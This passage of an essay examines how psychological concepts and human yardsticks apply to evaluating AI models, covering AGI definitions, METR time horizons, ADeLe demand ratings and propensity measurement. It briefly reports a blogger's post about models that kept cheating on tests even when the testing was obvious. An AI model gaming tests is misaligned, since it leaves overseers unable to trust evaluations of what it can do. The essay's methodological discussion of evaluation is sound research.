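Unlike animals, language models share no ancestor with us, so we cannot use homology to infer a similar mind from similar behaviour. They resemble people because they were trained on human text. This training might produce mechanisms similar to ours, and Birch suggests that the most efficient way to mimic the outputs of a human brain may be to recreate some of its processes. But training might also produce similar words by very different means, and we cannot tell which has happened from the words alone.

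Birch thinks behaviour could be a sign of feeling even in a system that runs on silicon. He imagines simulated creatures, about as complex as fruit flies, that evolve over thousands of generations in a virtual world and start to tend their injuries. They would never have had contact with a real insect, so they could not be imitating one, and Birch would take the behaviour seriously as a possible sign of feeling. He would do the same for a complete neuron-by-neuron copy of an insect's or a mouse's brain that behaved like the original.

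Nobody has made such a copy. A project called OpenWorm has tried since 2011 to emulate a worm with only 302 neurons. In 2014 it connected an early version to a Lego robot, which stopped moving forward when something stimulated its nose. The emulation is still incomplete, partly because a map of the connections does not show how strongly one neuron influences another.

Animals distantly related to humans may still help researchers understand AI. In the 2023 essay on YFile, Andrews and Birch point out that theories of consciousness rely mostly on evidence from humans, so researchers cannot use them to separate what consciousness requires from what happens to be true of us. Studying monkeys and rats does not help much, because they and we probably inherited consciousness from a common ancestor. Octopuses, crabs and bees may have evolved it separately. If all of them turned out to share the same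 kinds of processing, researchers would have a better idea of what to look for in a machine.

AI systems do not share our ancestry as animals do, which for now is mainly a reason for caution. If a behaviour would make a mental process likely in a chimpanzee, the same behaviour in a model should convince us less, because we start with less reason to expect the process in a model.

### A population that changes within months

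Many AI models are related to each other. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard of about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few pre-trained ones. Suppose a study includes eight models built on the same base, which all score 4 on some trait, and two unrelated models that score 2. The average over the ten models is 3.6, but the average over the three families is 2.7. Contreras had a smaller version of this problem, as the verbosity factor weakened without OpenAI's four models. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting each family once, or by checking whether a result holds when each family is left out in turn.

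Researchers who test AI systems also have to work quickly, because new versions appear often. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. These documents cover three versions of Mythos in five months. By contrast, dogs change little between experiments, and a psychologist who calibrates a test on adults can expect it to suit next year's adults too.

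Findings about models can become outdated even faster. The blogger peralice, who tested Fable 5.2, had published a post about models that kept cheating when it was obvious that they were being tested. Four days later, peralice had a model that did not fit that description.

Models can also outgrow a test. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To do so, METR would have needed to develop harder tasks.

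As simple controls, researchers can report the exact model version and date, keep copies of open-weight models to test again later, and give the same items to old and new models so that a change in scores does not merely reflect a change in the test. But items that stay in use for long enough may end up in the training data, so researchers have to choose between keeping a test stable and keeping it secret. Conventional psychological testing has no methods that stay valid without a fixed population, and Sühr and colleagues suggest that the field will need such methods if the population of models keeps changing too fast to define.

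## The case for keeping human concepts and human yardsticks

People change far more slowly than AI models, so comparisons with people stay useful for longer than comparisons between models. Supporters of human concepts don't have to defend the personality questionnaires. Many of them distrust self-report too and trust experiments more.

### Models as participants

Machine psychology treats language models as participants in psychology experiments and looks for patterns in their responses. The 2024 version of *Machine Psychology* advises reading a model's answers to a personality questionnaire as facts about that model under one particular prompt. It favors controlled experiments in which researchers predict what a participant will do if it has some ability or habit, and what it will do if it doesn't.

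People often judge an argument by its conclusion instead of its logic. Many accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the conclusion doesn't follow, since things that aren't flowers also need water. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave language models logic tasks from psychology. Like people, the models reasoned more accurately about familiar and believable situations than about unbelievable or abstract ones. This finding helps researchers predict where a model will go wrong, which an average score on a logic benchmark would not, and it requires no assumptions about how the model reasons. Researchers can also run such experiments on models whose developers keep the internal workings secret.

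Critics object that words such as "reasoning" and "intuition" describe human minds, which work differently from models. *Machine Psychology* replies that these words do not map neatly onto brain activity in people either, and that they are useful because they help explain behaviour. Suppose an assistant puts a meeting in the calendar for Tuesday, tells a colleague it is on Tuesday and books a train for Tuesday. Saying that the assistant believes the meeting is on Tuesday summarises these actions and lets us predict what it will do next. A difference in mechanism is therefore not by itself a reason to reject psychological words. But they are only worth using if they predict something, and self-reported agreeableness mostly did not.

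### Human concepts as first guesses

We have reason to expect human patterns in language models because they learn to predict text that people wrote. What people write depends on what they believe, want and find easy to understand, so a model that predicts it well may have picked up some of the structure behind it.

Some evidence supports using human psychological tests on language models. In a sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first think the man hunted the deer, then have to reinterpret the sentence. *Machine Psychology* cites research in which language models responded to such sentences much as people do. It also reports that larger models tend to match people's answers and errors more closely when a sentence implies more than its literal meaning. GPT-3 shared some well-known human biases in decision-making.

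By 2024, however, those biases had largely disappeared from the newest models. The old problems may have become too easy, or the models may have seen them in training. Shared errors are also weak evidence of shared mechanisms. "Hunted" is often followed by the thing hunted, so a program that had learned only which words go together would make the same error with the deer. Human concepts are a reasonable place to start because models are trained on human text, but that training does not show that a model works as we do.

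De Waal's heuristic anthropomorphism uses human experience only to suggest hypotheses about animals. He also expected researchers to draw on what they know about the species. For a language model, that knowledge would include how it splits text into tokens and what its developers rewarded.

Everyday psychological words can also group behaviours for study, as Andrews argued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne, who collected reports of "tactical deception" in primates in 1988. "Deception" came from ordinary talk about people, but it gave researchers a set of cases to analyse, and they refined the categories as evidence came in. AI researchers use "sycophancy" similarly. It covers both praising a weak essay and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, although the two outputs may have no words in common. If models that do one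 turn out not to do the other, researchers can split the category.

Sühr and colleagues' comparison with a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm suggests a stronger objection, that some human attributes cannot apply to a machine. The philosopher Brian Keeley distinguishes attributing a quality to something that could never have it from attributing a quality to something that could have it but doesn't. Attributing a pulse to a robot arm is the first kind of mistake. Nobody has shown that attributing working memory or deception to a language model is the same kind of mistake, so researchers have to investigate. The case for keeping human concepts is weaker for awareness and similar concepts. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina warn that these "rich psychological concepts" can imply that a system has moral standing or moral responsibility, which an experiment on its behaviour may do nothing to establish.

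### Comparing results and claiming a shared trait

Many decisions about AI also require a comparison with people. An employer considering an AI system for work that people do now has to compare the two. A court deciding a negligence claim about an automated service might ask what a competent person would have done. Governments want to know whether a system could carry out a cyberattack that would otherwise take a team of experts.

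The popularity of one chart shows how strong this demand is. METR, the organisation that tested Claude Mythos 5, plots how long people need for tasks that AI systems can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that it also helped campaigners for a slowdown in AI development, including Senator Bernie Sanders. Most of these people could not have used a scale whose units applied only to machines.

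But such decisions often don't require people and AI systems to share a trait. If a hospital gives the same 1,000 scans to a radiologist and an AI system, and the system makes fewer mistakes, the hospital can conclude that the system did better on scans like these. If it also concludes that the system has better visual skills, it will expect the system to notice a scan labelled with the wrong patient's name, as a radiologist with good eyes probably would. That expectation assumes that abilities go together in the system as they do in people, and the 1,000 scans provide no evidence of that.

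Some human yardsticks require more assumptions than others. Three prominent ones range from a test of specific human abilities to a simple comparison of what people and machines can accomplish.

### A definition of general intelligence in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper makes this measurable using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities such as associative memory at the bottom. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis of more than a century of ability tests, and most major IQ tests now follow it.

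The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped write the AGI definition, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They included smell, touch and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out because they wanted to measure a mind and not its sensors or motors. McGrew's list also treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while the AGI definition scores them as two of its ten components, each worth 10 points.

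| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
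| Long-term memory storage | learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | understanding and producing sound | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The definition divides each component's points among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning, and 1 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and the single point for unstated rules. The definition describes tasks and gives examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so people can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders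 may reach different totals.

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest severe amnesia in a person. People who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others. Critics of human yardsticks argue that abilities as uneven as GPT-5's break this pattern of correlations, which the human categories depend on.

This objection confuses correlation, which describes differences between respondents, with unevenness, which describes one respondent's scores. If three models score 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics and 0, 20 and 40 on memory, every model is much worse at memory, yet the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found many AI abilities to be highly correlated with the amount of computation used in pre-training. Abilities therefore do seem to rise together across models,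 though computation may explain this better than intelligence, as Sühr and colleagues warned.

The objection is stronger inside a single component. GPT-5 earned both points for working memory with text, neither of the two for sound, 1 of 4 for images and 1 of 2 for combining the senses. Its total of 4 out of 10 describes none of these results well. If we can predict little about a model's memory for sounds from its memory for text, "working memory" may be the wrong category for models, even if it is useful for people. Scores from two models cannot settle this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the tests' validation on people cannot settle it either.

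Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their tests are meant to expose this unevenness. They describe "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. A system that cannot form lasting memories can reread a very long transcript each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. Users may believe the first system has a memory like theirs until a project lasts for weeks and the transcript grows too long to reread. This is a good argument for testing the abilities separately, although other categories might expose the same weaknesses.

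They also recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system could score 90 while having no long-term memory at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps a single score but calculates it with a range of averages, some of which fall sharply when any ability is weak. A system with 100% on nine components and 10% on the tenth has an ordinary average of 91%, a geometric mean of 79% and a harmonic mean of 53%. The right average depends on how far strengths can make up for weaknesses in the system's work. For example, a translator may manage without long-term memory, which a project manager needs.

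### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's more cautious framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), draws ten faculties from research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

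The framework covers what a system can do without specifying how. Burnell and colleagues expect that some parts of human cognition will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have some processes people lack. Speed matters in practice, but they leave it out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues had made speed a tenth of their score.

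To evaluate a system, researchers first give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks are kept private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent group checks them. Researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty and report the ten results as a profile.

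A profile shows unevenness that a single total would hide, but its meaning still depends on how human abilities correlate. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (0.5¹⁰). The real share is larger because human abilities are correlated, but it is still well below half. A system that reached the median on every faculty would therefore be a more consistent all-rounder than most people.

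The two frameworks also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test the whole system, including any built-in search or code, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues treat search as a way of covering up poor memory. The choice depends on whether the goal is to predict how useful a product will be or to find out which abilities the underlying model lacks.

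The framework is still a plan. Its published profiles describe imaginary systems, and it identifies large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR's chart requires the fewest assumptions about what machines and people have in common. It plots a system's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people. The horizon is not how long the system itself works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

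To calculate it, METR first needs human times. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

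log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more capable system, and β is how quickly its success falls each time task length doubles. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A hypothetical system with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is about 1.39 and the horizon drops to 26 minutes.

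METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. As recently as March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about 12 hours of human work for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks at the time to be more precise, and has since added some.

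The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Multiplying every human time by the same number changes every horizon by the same factor, so the growth rate stays the same.

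A time horizon requires only that tasks which take people longer are generally harder for the model. The model's abilities need not correlate as a person's do. Nguyen and Fithian tested this requirement by estimating how difficult each task was for 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. So although the unit is easy to understand, a tenfold increase does not always represent the same amount of progress. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

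Uneven abilities still limit what we can infer from a time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon does not mean the system has an even chance on any particular task of that length. Abilities differ even more between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. When it revised its tasks in January, METR (2026) noted the importance of defining which tasks it wanted to measure performance on.

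The November update also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap between benchmark results and real work can be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on research tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

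METR responds that a time horizon describes a particular set of tasks, mostly well-specified software work that a computer can score. It compares a model with a skilled newcomer to a project, and METR says that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. This narrower reading answers the objection about uneven abilities, but an employer whose work looks different needs a separate measurement. The time people need for a task also combines everything that slows them down, from reading a long file to finding a subtle idea, so researchers have to look at what each task demands to explain why GPT-5 always passes one two-hour task and always fails another.

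## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A small reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both benchmarks were designed to test mathematical reasoning, but these scores suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) explains such differences by rating what each question requires. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), places questions and models on the same 18 scales, so researchers can compare a model's abilities directly with a question's demands.

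### From rated questions to an ability profile

Each scale has a rubric, a written guide for rating a question's demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three examples for each level. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unusual a question is, and volume, which is how much work it involves. Ten easy sums require no more mathematical ability than one, but they give a model more chances to make a mistake. The researchers also rate how hard the answer is to guess, from 0 to 100, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

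A single difficulty score would mix these demands. In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. This task might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers took questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They removed those that GPT-4o judged subjective, ambiguous or wrongly marked, and those where two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right. GPT-4o then rated the remaining 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings.

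To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For level 3 of natural science, for example, they use only questions on which no other demand is above 3, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. The 18 estimates form the model's ability profile.

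By this method, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had contained 500 copies of every level 5 question, that percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the ability estimate would still have been 4.3.

To forecast a model's results, the researchers train a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on that model's successes and failures. The random forest estimates how the model's chance of success depends on a question's demands. Anyone can then rate the demands of a new question and forecast the result without running the model.

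### An invented example

Suppose Model A has an ability of 4.5 in logical reasoning and 2.5 in science, while Model B has 2.5 in reasoning and 4.5 in science. A logic puzzle demands level 4 reasoning and no science. A question about a specialist fact demands level 4 science and no reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also tested a formula simple enough to work by hand. Leaving guessing aside, it starts with a chance of success for each scale:

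chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

The forecast is the geometric mean of these chances, which for two scales is the square root of their product.

| Invented case | Chance on reasoning | Chance on science | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, logic puzzle | 62% | 92% | 76% |
| Model A, science fact | 99% | 18% | 42% |
| Model B, logic puzzle | 18% | 99% | 42% |
| Model B, science fact | 92% | 62% | 76% |

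A benchmark with equal numbers of both questions would give each model about 59%, although they suit different jobs.

The formula overestimates how well a model with one serious weakness will do. It gives Model A a 42% chance on the science fact, although good reasoning does little to make up for missing knowledge. With 18 scales, a model with an 18% chance on one and 100% on all the others would still get a forecast of 91%. This is a good reason to prefer the random forest, which estimates from actual results how much each shortfall matters.

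### Benchmarks that measure something else

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. They call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions demand at least level 2 on average, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if its average demand for every unrelated ability is below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. TimeQA and TempReason, which are meant to measure reasoning about the timing of events, were sensitive only to everyday knowledge. MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, was sensitive only to attention, because the model has to find the relevant details in the information it receives.

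The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers had to translate each benchmark's claims into their own terms, so other choices would change some of these verdicts. A set of uniformly difficult logic problems would fail the sensitivity test even though it demanded a lot of logic. But we would also learn little about most models from such a set, since weak ones would fail nearly every problem and strong ones would pass.

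The profiles also explain the DeepSeek model's scores. Its abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. The hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5, the levels at which the model's success rate falls fastest. The model scored 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH and slightly lower, 59.1%, on GPQA, a set of science questions that demands less reasoning but more scientific knowledge.

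Designers can also misread their own results. Zhou and colleagues discuss RIMO, an olympiad benchmark with one version that requires numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Its designers blamed weak reasoning for the lower scores on proofs. But the proofs also required more skill in writing and in monitoring one's own thinking, and the designers graded them differently.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Their knowledge depended mostly on their size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better at reasoning, at picking out relevant information and at understanding other minds. Within the Meta and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest.

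All these models are now old, and the battery was already too easy to measure the best of them well. It has few good questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest models got many of those right. To complete each curve, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumed point half of the total weight. An estimated ability of 6 or 7 therefore depends heavily on an assumption about questions that are not in the test. Measuring the models of late 2026 would require much harder questions.

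### Forecasting single answers

The accuracy figures below are the probability that, given one question a model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success. Guessing would score .50.

On new questions from familiar tasks, the random forest scored .84 on average, about the same as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to make forecasts from the text of the questions. When the researchers held back whole tasks from training, the random forest scored .81, the Llama predictor .79, and a predictor based on numerical summaries of the words .74. When they held back whole benchmarks, the random forest scored .75 and both alternatives lost much more accuracy. The random forest's predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

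Zhou and colleagues also tried simpler sets of ratings:

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and guessability | .84 | .81 | .75 |
| The six most useful ratings | .81 | .78 | .74 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability | .74 | .70 | .64 |
| One overall rating of difficulty | .73 | .70 | .70 |

GPT-4o produced the overall rating by scoring each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The full set of ratings beat it by .11 on familiar tasks but only by .05 on new benchmarks, where forecasts would be most useful. On those new benchmarks, six ratings did almost as well as the full set. The researchers chose the six using results from the whole battery, so the comparison is biased in their favor, but it still suggests that forecasting alone does not require 18 concepts. Zhou and colleagues keep the others because the most useful ratings differ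 between model families, and a scale that adds little today may matter for later models.

These averages also give more weight to more accurate models and hide large differences between models. When another model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the ratings, the predictor scored .80 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks but only .67 for o1, the most accurate model in the study.

### Familiar concepts on a new scale

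The paper's last author, José Hernández-Orallo, has long worked on universal psychometrics, which aims to measure people, animals and machines within one framework. The 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* brought together lists of abilities from human psychology, research on animal cognition and AI. Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed 14 general abilities in 2019. To study how AI might affect jobs, Tolan and colleagues wrote rubrics two years later for deciding whether a task needs each ability. The 11 general scales in ADeLe adapt seven of those abilities and replace the yes-or-no decision with levels.

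Most of the concepts are therefore familiar. The sources from human psychology include the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues used to define general intelligence. Metacognition and quantitative reasoning are standard topics in the field, and understanding other minds is the ability Premack and Woodruff looked for in chimpanzees. Even guessability has a counterpart in the mathematics of human testing. Atypicality seems the most specific to AI. The researchers included it because models may have memorised common questions, although coached pupils pose a similar problem.

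The method for choosing the scales is newer. Psychologists usually group human abilities by how they correlate across people. Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one but not the other, whether or not the two correlate in any population. This avoids assuming that a machine's abilities go together as human abilities do. But they also require every scale to be understandable to people, so the catalogue excludes any ability that nobody can describe in ordinary language.

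The levels themselves depend on people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, which means one in 10 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The formal definition uses random groups of 10^l people and asks whether at least 95% of the groups would include someone who gets the answer right. A question belongs at the lowest level that passes. (The paper has "highest", which must be a slip, because larger groups only make a correct answer more likely.)

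The researchers based the knowledge levels on education statistics and extended the rule to the other scales. They have not calibrated the levels by giving the questions to large groups of people. They describe the results as ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. But by their own rule of thumb, 100 times fewer people can solve a level 4 question than a level 2 question, and it is unclear why that difference should mean twice the demand. Ranking questions by demand requires much weaker assumptions.

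### A language model as the rater

Human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that pace, one person would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to make all 289,944 ratings, so the method is practical only with a language model as the rater.

Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings by rating 50 questions for each scale themselves. Three people rated each question, and the raters discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their final ones, averaging .86 on an index where anything above .70 usually counts as good. DeepSeek-V3's ratings scored .83 and led to similarly accurate forecasts. Raters who had not worked on the project might still read the rubrics differently.

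GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested. If it misjudged the same questions that it answered wrongly, the ratings would partly reflect its own weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation on average between its rating errors and its failures (−.06). But the correlations for single scales ranged from −.35 to .38, and with only 50 questions per scale, this check could easily miss a real problem.

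A larger difficulty is that the rubrics describe what makes a question hard for people, so they can miss demands that affect only models. Singh and Strouse found that splitting long numbers into tokens from the right made addition much easier for language models. The sums stayed the same, so they would get the same level on a rubric for quantitative reasoning either way. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with wording. Two versions of a question will typically get the same ratings even if they lead a model to different answers.

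### Abilities inferred from benchmark scores

Other researchers identify the abilities statistically, by applying factor analysis to many models' scores on many benchmarks. In 2023 Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three underlying abilities, or latent factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found only one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the two studies used different samples of models.

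In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that such factors are often stand-ins for model size. Suppose three models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 20, 40 and 60 on mathematics and 50, 60 and 70 on grammar. The scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so one factor can account for both, and it ranks the models exactly by size. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

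This factor could be a general ability that larger models have more of, or mathematics and grammar could be separate skills that both improve with size. The three models fit either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to compare models of the same size and check whether those that are better at mathematics are also better at grammar.

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced a related method from computer science called observational scaling laws. The method compresses benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses these to predict performance on other tasks. According to Kearns, the most important of these numbers again mostly reflects model size. The method also doesn't account for measurement error, so it can treat quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

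Kearns combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. Kearns tested this on results from a public leaderboard of open models. The dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared, and the structured model fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, even after a penalty for complexity. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws.

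But parameter count is only a rough measure of what went into a model. It leaves out the quality of the training data and any extra training in reasoning, which made a large difference in Zhou and colleagues' study. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so researchers cannot easily include those models. As with any factor analysis, a different sample of models may produce different factors, and researchers must still interpret each one.

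ADeLe avoids some of these problems, because the researchers name the abilities in advance and estimate them from a single model's answers. But the estimates can still depend on which demands occur together in the test, so Zhou and colleagues overstate their case when they describe them as completely independent of other tasks and systems. In their battery, questions that demand a lot of learning and abstraction usually also demand a lot of logical reasoning, with a correlation above .80. A model that is good at abstraction but poor at logic would fail many of these questions and get a low score for both. Zhou and colleagues concede in their supplement that the estimates depend on such correlations. Better estimates would require questions that each place a high demand on only one scale.

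### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

A model with enough ability to answer well may still guess when it should admit that it doesn't know. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore extend the method to propensities, which are systematic tendencies such as caution or bias. More ability normally helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In their example, a model chooses between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average ($15). A reckless model might choose the $500 gamble, while an overcautious one would take the $10.

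Each question therefore gets a band of suitable propensities instead of a single demand level:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and a sets how steeply the chance of success falls near those limits. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the invented example, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and A scales the curve so that the chance of success is 100% in the middle of the band. In the money example, the band runs from −3 (reckless) to 1 (slightly cautious). With the researchers' adjustment for the width of the band and a basic steepness of 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose well, one at 1 has a chance of about 54%, and one at 3 has a chance of about 4%. If u is infinite, a model cannot have too much of the propensity, and the equation becomes an ordinary ability curve. Psychologists already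 had similar "ideal-point" models for people.

The researchers tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They used prompts to push models from six families towards either end of each scale. The propensity estimates reflected these changes and predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining propensities with abilities predicted it better than either alone. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) report that including ultracrepidarianism improved predictions on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, but a propensity can be irrelevant to other tasks.

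As in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, these differences came from prompts, so they say little about whether models differ in these ways without them.

Romero and colleagues have since expanded the set to 28 propensities, including the Big Five, psychopathy, the need for power and ten basic human values. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then rated them without seeing those bands. It matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This tests whether two AI models agree on each question's band, and the researchers stress that it does not measure any system's propensities.

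All 28 concepts come from existing research, much of it on people. The battery has separate scales for needing achievement and for valuing it, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction may not hold for AI. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits were almost indistinguishable across 244 models, so far fewer than 28 scales may be enough to describe how models differ. Researchers could test this by giving the battery to many models without telling them how to behave, and checking which scales still distinguish one model from another.

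## New constructs and new words for machine behaviour

Familiar names, such as "extraversion" in Romero and colleagues' battery, make a score easy to understand, but readers may then assume that the machine has the trait that the word describes in people. This is the jingle fallacy, psychologists' term for treating two things as the same because they share a name.

### What to call a score

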